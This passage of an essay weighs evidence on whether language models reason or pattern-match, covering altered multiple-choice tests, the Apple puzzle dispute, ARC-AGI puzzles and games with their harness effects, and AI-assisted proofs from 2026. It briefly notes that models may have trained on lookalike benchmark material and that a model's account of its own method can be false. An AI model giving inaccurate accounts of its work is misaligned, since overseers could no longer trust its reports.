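*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) introduces an alteration for multiple-choice tests that replaces the right option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right answer. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Canberra, Perth and Melbourne. A model can pick Canberra because the word is associated with the question. Once Canberra is replaced, the model has to reject the three other cities.

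*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), by the same team, reports results for 16 models. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and several large, widely used models did worse than chance. Scores fell further on a public benchmark than on a private set of exam questions, which suggests that some models had been trained on the public benchmark. A model's size poorly predicted how far its score fell, but recent models trained specifically to reason lost much less accuracy.

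The test doesn't separate reasoning from memory quite as cleanly as the researchers say. Someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital can see that it isn't on the list without reasoning about Perth. The change stops a model from recognising the right option, but not from recalling the fact. Models may also have learned from real exams that "none of the above" is usually wrong. Relying on that pattern about exams, rather than one about Australia, would produce scores below chance.

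### Is chain of thought a mirage?

In 2025 a team at Arizona State University argued that chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer, is a "brittle mirage". The team trained a model from scratch on two operations with letters, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. One operation moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns A into N. The other rotates the letters within a word, so APPLE becomes EAPPL.

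After the model had learned its task, the researchers altered the task slightly. A model trained on one operation failed on the other. A model trained only on four-letter words did badly on words of three or five letters, and added or removed letters to get back to four. Putting a few meaningless symbols in front of the word also disrupted the model's working. The researchers concluded that language models are "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

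The result is real but is weaker evidence about chatbots than the conclusion suggests. The model was trained only on these letter puzzles, and if every word in its training data had four letters, nothing in the data indicated that words could have five. Marcus's networks failed on odd numbers for much the same reason. A commercial model has trained on words of every length. Training from scratch also doesn't always produce such a rigid model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's small transformer learned through reinforcement learning to merge steps that its training text had always kept separate.

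The Arizona State team also asked a version of Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It worked out that 1776 was a leap year, but then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question in 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got it right.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

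- Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping. Two rows of n checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing. Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
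- Blocks World. The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size with models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. When the researchers put a step-by-step method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers saw these results as signs of a basic limit on such models' reasoning.

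### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results mostly reflected the experiment's design. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The clearest error was in River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models received zeros for not solving it.

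Lawsen's other main objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so the solution for 15 disks would need about 330,000, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some answers stopped early, with a note that the rest was left out to avoid making them too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

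Lawsen acknowledges that the length limit doesn't explain all the failures. A 12-disk solution would fit within the limit, but most models failed before nine disks. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and kept their conclusion. They point out that the eight-disk solution has 255 moves, and that models typically made their first illegal move at around the 40th. They also rejected letting models write programs, comparing it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

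Each side has a point about the programs. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write the program from memory, and doing so is weak evidence that it can reason its way to a solution. But failing to list the moves is also weak evidence that it can't reason. A model that is given the method and makes a mistake at move 40 has failed at careful copying and bookkeeping, and most people would probably fail too if they had to write out hundreds of moves without checking.

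The three-pair River Crossing puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four. It could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, so neither output limits nor the difficulty of sustaining a long list of moves can explain the River Crossing failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. This result supports the pattern-recognition view better than any other in the study, but critics have paid it less attention than the puzzles that were impossible to solve.

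### How small errors produce a sudden collapse

Small errors in a long task can cause a sudden collapse, even if the model hasn't run out of understanding. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves. Its first error would come at around move 100 on average, which is about where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong with ten disks. But that error rate doesn't fit the small puzzles, because it predicts 73% success with five disks, where Claude was almost perfect.

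Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a better formula. They assume that attention is slightly inaccurate, that these inaccuracies build up together as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

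accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The last column of this table uses r = 0.0001, chosen here only to show the shape of the curve:

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors, 1% per move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 1% |

Accuracy stays near 100% and then drops steeply, although the model itself doesn't change at that point. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. For Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve. Since the models only had to follow the rule, they think the collapse comes from accumulated noise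 and not from a failure of reasoning.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit a lot of data, so the match alone doesn't prove the mechanism. But the formula didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary addition at all until the researchers made the model follow one fixed procedure. They suspect that the model had been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be another example of understanding in fragments. Having the model label each digit with its place in the number was a partial remedy. The weaker Gemini model multiplied more accurately with labels than the stronger model did without them.

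### Newer models, with and without code

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Apple experiment's general design with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They report the same abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, and take them as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that real reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also point out that a small, constant error rate per move produces a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi, so the drops show that these models still had a limit but can't show what causes it.

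*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using a task with no familiar version for a model to remember. A hidden formula has many terms, each true or false for a given row of data. The row's label is 1 if an odd number of its active terms are true, and 0 otherwise. The model gets the terms found so far and has to find the next one. Suppose a row has three active terms, of which one is known to be true, one is known to be false, and one is unknown. If the row's label is 0, the number of true terms must be even, so the unknown term is true for that row. A solver can identify the term by comparing many rows.

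Every stage uses the same method, but later stages require the model to work through more known terms for each row. As the number of terms grew, models without tools became much less likely to find the next one, and smaller models failed earlier than leading ones. When the models could write and run code, this decline largely disappeared, even for small models. Each formula was random, so the models couldn't have looked up the answer and had to write a program that suited the task.

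This helps to settle what the Apple dispute was about. Koplow and colleagues' models could state the procedure precisely enough for a computer to run, even at a depth where they could no longer carry it out themselves. Their failures therefore don't show that they had no grasp of the procedure. The pattern-recognition view is right that a network on its own is unreliable over long chains of exact steps, and this was still true of leading models in 2026.

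### People make similar mistakes

All these tests are based on the assumption that a system that really reasons would ignore irrelevant changes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people ignore them. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a missing word and two options for it. In one scene, soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the options are that the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The soup isn't on the stove, so the better answer is "colder", but people and models both tended to choose "warmer".

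People got 71% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and details that shouldn't matter had a large effect. With coffee in place of soup, 79% chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did with stew. People were also better at judging whether someone who turns around is still north of Chicago than whether they are still north of a painting. A second group who saw their failed questions again tended to make the same mistakes, so these weren't just lapses of attention. The models' errors followed a similar pattern. Across question types, the accuracy of one open model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's.

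Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at Gemma's attention heads. Some responded mainly to the things mentioned, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation between them, such as north or south. When they switched off the first kind, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the second kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. So the model represented the abstract relations, but its human-like answers depended mostly on the particular content.

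The experiment undermines the common inference that a model isn't reasoning if an irrelevant change causes it to make errors, since by that standard people aren't reasoning either. It doesn't show that human brains work like Gemma, because the researchers could switch off parts of the model but not parts of a brain, and people can also stop, think again and see their mistake. A fairer test of whether a model depends too much on wording is whether irrelevant changes mislead it more often than they mislead people. On these questions GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, well above the human average, and their errors were less like people's because they avoided many of the usual traps.

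Models can also miss things that people take for granted. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one example, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn he will get €50, and Paul hasn't mowed it. People tend to conclude that he didn't get the money. Strictly, Mary's sentence leaves open that he earned it some other way. Some models followed this strict reading, which the researchers counted as a failure to reason as people do. In the kiwi problem, models lost marks for doing the opposite, assuming that a detail must matter because someone had mentioned it.

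## How AI systems fare on unfamiliar puzzles and games

Altering a familiar problem shows how much a model depends on the familiar version, but a task with no familiar version is a harder test. The pattern-recognition view predicts that deep learning systems will fail such tasks, and François Chollet has been building puzzles and games to test this since 2019. The results supported him for about five years, until AI systems began to pass his tests.

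### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. Suppose two people learn a card game until they win equally often, but one needs 10 games and the other 10,000. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, provided that both began with the same knowledge. Otherwise the comparison means little, because someone who has played a hundred similar games would also learn fast.

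A fair test therefore needs tasks that nobody has practised and that require very little prior knowledge. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects hold together when they move or that a closed shape has an inside. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines human-level intelligence in the same way, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

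In the original puzzles, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a simple puzzle in that style, invented for illustration:

- In the first pair, a ring of blue cells surrounds one black cell, which turns yellow.
- In the second pair there are two such rings, one with a gap in its side. Only the cell inside the closed ring turns yellow.
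- In the third pair, a closed ring surrounds a block of six black cells, two rows of three, and all six turn yellow.

After the first pair, the rule could be "fill every ring" or "colour any cell that has blue on all four sides". The second pair rules out filling every ring, and the third rules out the other option, because none of the six cells has blue on more than two sides. "Fill any area that blue completely encloses" fits all three pairs. If the new grid contains a closed L-shaped loop and a U that is open at the top, the solver should fill the L and leave the U empty, although neither shape has appeared before. A network could learn this rule from thousands of examples, but this puzzle provides only three, and the next puzzle has a different rule.

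### From 0% to 91% on the grid puzzles

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Making language models bigger hardly improved their scores. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, but its puzzles required several steps of reasoning and took people about five minutes each. The foundation also holds a yearly competition in which teams' systems try to solve hidden puzzles.

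| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, searching through combinations of hand-written operations | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition score, from a system that trained further during the test | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2 with a harness by the start-up Poetiq | 75% |
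| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

The Poetiq result comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The latest competition results came out on December 4, 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the winner.

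Chollet was right that making models bigger would not be enough. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The systems that passed used extra computation during the test.

But systems that can't hold a conversation can still score well on these puzzles, so a good score doesn't require broad intelligence. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69%.

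### Practising on lookalike puzzles

The foundation also came to suspect that leading models had been trained on puzzles like the ones in its tests. A laboratory can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. A hidden puzzle may then closely resemble one the model has already solved. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives one piece of evidence, from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

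This strongly suggests that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material. The training may have been accidental, since the public puzzles are all over the web, and it's unclear how much it raised the model's score. Even so, it was no longer enough to keep the test puzzles secret, and they also had to differ in kind from the public ones.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by playing what the keys do, what the shapes are and how to win. Each level adds something new to what the player learned in the earlier ones.

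The designers avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing games. They also checked that their games differed enough from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them.

The score follows from Chollet's definition. For each completed level, it compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

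level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 4%, and the foundation stops the run at that point. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. A total of 40% doesn't mean the AI completed 40% of the games.

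The foundation's claim that people can solve all of the games is true in a limited sense. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two people completed. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

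The scores below are for hidden games. The standard harness is the foundation's minimal software, and the adapter is a version of it that keeps a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
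| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In May, when the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both models still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about four months later, Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when the systems won.

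### How the harness changes the score

The same model can score 62.7% or 99.9% because the two harnesses keep different information from earlier turns. OpenAI had found this in July when it investigated Sol's poor results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had its past moves and a few brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and had to work the game out again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so Sol lost its early discoveries.

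OpenAI changed both settings to the ones it uses in its own products, so the new harness kept Sol's reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced roughly a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison isn't fair because Sol's figure is for the easier public games.

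People made a similar mistake with Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With preserved reasoning, it rose from perhaps 30% to 99.9%, if we accept an estimate for Sol that intenex, a Hacker News commenter, quoted from the published scorecard. Either way, it was a very large improvement in two months.

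Constantin's title goes too far, though. The adapter can preserve what the model has worked out, but it contains no information about any game, so the model still has to work out each game itself. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, so much of its difficulty there seems to have been choosing what to write down for later.

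Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard one treats every company's model alike, and the foundation thinks a future human-level system should cope with it. But the human testers remembered what they had just been thinking, so the adapter seems to give more equal conditions for comparing models with people. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings were fair if they were available to every customer and the company hadn't developed them for the benchmark.

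A harness designed around particular games can raise a model's score on some games and not on others. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from a Duke University team, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and plan with it. Their 99% score covers only public games, and they reran the games with low scores using a stronger model and kept the better result. The foundation doesn't count scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying moves people had made.

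### Did the laboratories train for the games?

If laboratories trained their models on lookalike grid puzzles, they could also have trained them on lookalike games. Outsiders can't rule this out for Astra, and the rapid rise from under 1% makes it reasonable to suspect. The important question is how much such training could achieve.

The practice games could teach a model to try each key early on, keep track of moving objects and expect certain kinds of trap, but not the rules of a hidden game that works differently. Luck wouldn't help much either, because the designers aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 attempts. A model that finishes in half the usual number of actions must be learning the rules from very few observations. The human testers had some practice too, since most adults have played a video game.

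Leaked test games could also explain the progress. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the games through the company's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they end up in later training data. The competition avoids this by using 55 other hidden games and running every entry offline. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open Chinese model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This entry tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. No part of it was trained on the test games. These results make a leak an unlikely explanation for the progress as a whole, but they are weaker evidence of general ability because the teams built their systems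 for this kind of game.

Astra's notes also suggest that it was learning rules. In one game it recorded the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to mechanisms it had identified by colour. In another it kept a line with the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. When the foundation let it run code, Astra built a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened.

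Earlier evidence showed that a model's description of its own method can be false. These notes are more trustworthy because Astra was using them to play. With the standard harness, they were the only part of its thinking that carried over from one move to the next. Astra could have learned the habit of writing such notes in training, but it had to discover what to put in them during the game.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra, an OpenAI system, builds symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Astra vindicates him only in part. He was right that such models are useful, but he had also doubted that neural networks could do without built-in machinery for symbols, and Astra may have learned to write its own. OpenAI hasn't explained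 enough about the system for outsiders to be sure.

The evidence refutes the claim that AI systems fail at unfamiliar tasks, at least for small worlds with fixed rules and a clear way to win. It doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as people in every sense. The score counts only actions within the game, so it leaves out everything the model learned beforehand and how much the run cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

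### What Chollet expected

Chollet's predictions were more accurate than his explanation. In February 2026, according to a post quoted in the discussion intenex started, he expected AI to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and sooner if large laboratories targeted it. He predicted that they would target it, as they had ARC-AGI-2, but that this would be harder and more expensive, according to a Fast Company excerpt in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and would challenge views people had formed from earlier models. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also now expects human-level AI sooner than he did before.

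He had reacted similarly to o3, writing in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

His explanation of why models failed at the games has held up less well. In an interview at the March launch for Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he repeated his argument about memorisation and retrieval, said that models were therefore "lost" in a new game, and blamed "the way the entire paradigm works". But the models failed partly because a harness kept deleting their reasoning. The paradigm was less limited than he believed, unless Astra works in some fundamentally new way.

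Chollet said in the same interview, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, that even a near-perfect score would not mean that an AI had reached human level. Critics sometimes accuse him of changing his standard whenever AI passes one of his tests, which is unfair in this case. The games require exploration, learning and a model of causes and effects, but only for a few minutes at a time and in worlds far simpler than the real one. The foundation likewise says that it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI.

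The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. In every puzzle and game so far, the solver has had to find a rule or goal that the designers chose. Faisal reports that the new test is meant to measure the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

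## Whether AI systems can discover and invent

Open problems in mathematics test the claim that AI systems can't make discoveries, and that their apparently new results are known ones or routine combinations of them. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a model can't have memorised it. In 2026 AI systems solved many open problems, including some of the most famous.

### How search goes beyond the data

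Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can take a model beyond the data it started with. The model attempts problems, an automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and the model trains on those. The original data shape what the model tries, and the check adds information that the data lacked.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then played against versions of itself, with the rules of Go determining who won. During a match it also looked ahead from promising moves and estimated which would lead to a win. On move 37 of the second game against Lee, it played a move that its own network estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won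 all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

In mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Suppose a proof needs five unusual steps, and a model has a 1% chance of proposing the right one each time. If it can test only complete proofs, it needs about ten billion (100⁵) attempts. If it can test each step before moving on, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 500 in total. If training on its successes then raises the chance per step to 10%, a similar proof takes about 50 attempts.

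The real saving is smaller, because Lean confirms that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. The model also needs a plan that divides the proof into claims worth proving, and choosing those claims is much of the skill. With 100 options at each of 30 steps, there are 10⁶⁰ possible paths, too many to search blindly, so the system has to pick out the promising ones, which it learns to do in training.

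### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A smooth formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that errors like this one never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 for a million. The errors depend on the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½.

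AI systems reached the proof in stages. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a different result about the zeta function. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which this result seemed to provide.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on one day, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an ironically titled post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, AI has now shown that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the critical line. Earlier methods couldn't rule out zeros almost ½ away. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What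 Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length, and the announcement makes fairly clear who did what. Alpöge had the two of them work on combining two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took over much of the technical argument and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI contributed indirectly, since Alpöge's timeline begins with one of its October results.

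The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written programs had checked the proof, and two other tools had confirmed that it proved the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis. Experts had vetted that statement.

### What was new in the proof

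The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler, related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation could have, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. For example, x³ has a zero at 0 that counts three times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions.

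A function has a repeated zero where both it and its slope are zero. For example, x² and its slope, 2x, are both zero at 0. Whole numbers don't have slopes, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for the primes.

Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts instead. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and in their argument each lift replaces one repeat. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as one that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

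The rest of the outline is more familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate uses the chain of lifts and other known tools to put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero to the right of the line would make one of these sums exceed its limit, so no zeros lie there. Zeros off the line come in mirror pairs, one on each side, so none lie to the left either.

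The novelty therefore seems to lie mainly in how the proof combines existing methods. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. The sorting was automatic and fairly rough, and Zador says he isn't a mathematician. But the result fits what Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before.

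Other results of 2026 also relied on human methods. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. But some results seem to contain new mathematical objects. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson calls a code used in that proof bizarre and completely new.

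Most of this does seem to be recombination, as a defender of the pattern-recognition view could still argue, but that is no longer much of a limit. Mathematicians had over 160 years to find the combination that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so finding it was hardly routine, and much of human mathematics also consists of joining known ideas.

### Results with less human help

Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much Claude could have done alone. The division of work is clearer for a result about minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest way to connect a set of points. Suppose cables between four towns cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D and 5 for B–D. One method goes through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that joins towns already connected. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C, and takes C–D, for a total of 7.

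Computer scientists wanted a method of sorting the cables whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of cables. Since 1995 they had had one that makes random choices, but the best known method without randomness fell just short. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, gives a method that reaches this speed without randomness. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

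OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication went against what many experts believed. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes n³ multiplications, so doubling n makes the job eight times as long. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and researchers have tried to lower the exponent ever since. In October OpenAI proved that it can be brought down to 9/4, at which doubling n makes the job about 4.8 times as long, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have given that answer. Aaronson had expected a proof of anything higher to be about as hard as some of the deepest open problems in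 computer science.

In July Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another, such as the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks areas near each point. For this rule it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial rule reverses it, sending (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that a polynomial reverse rule exists whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

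### Weaker results in AI research

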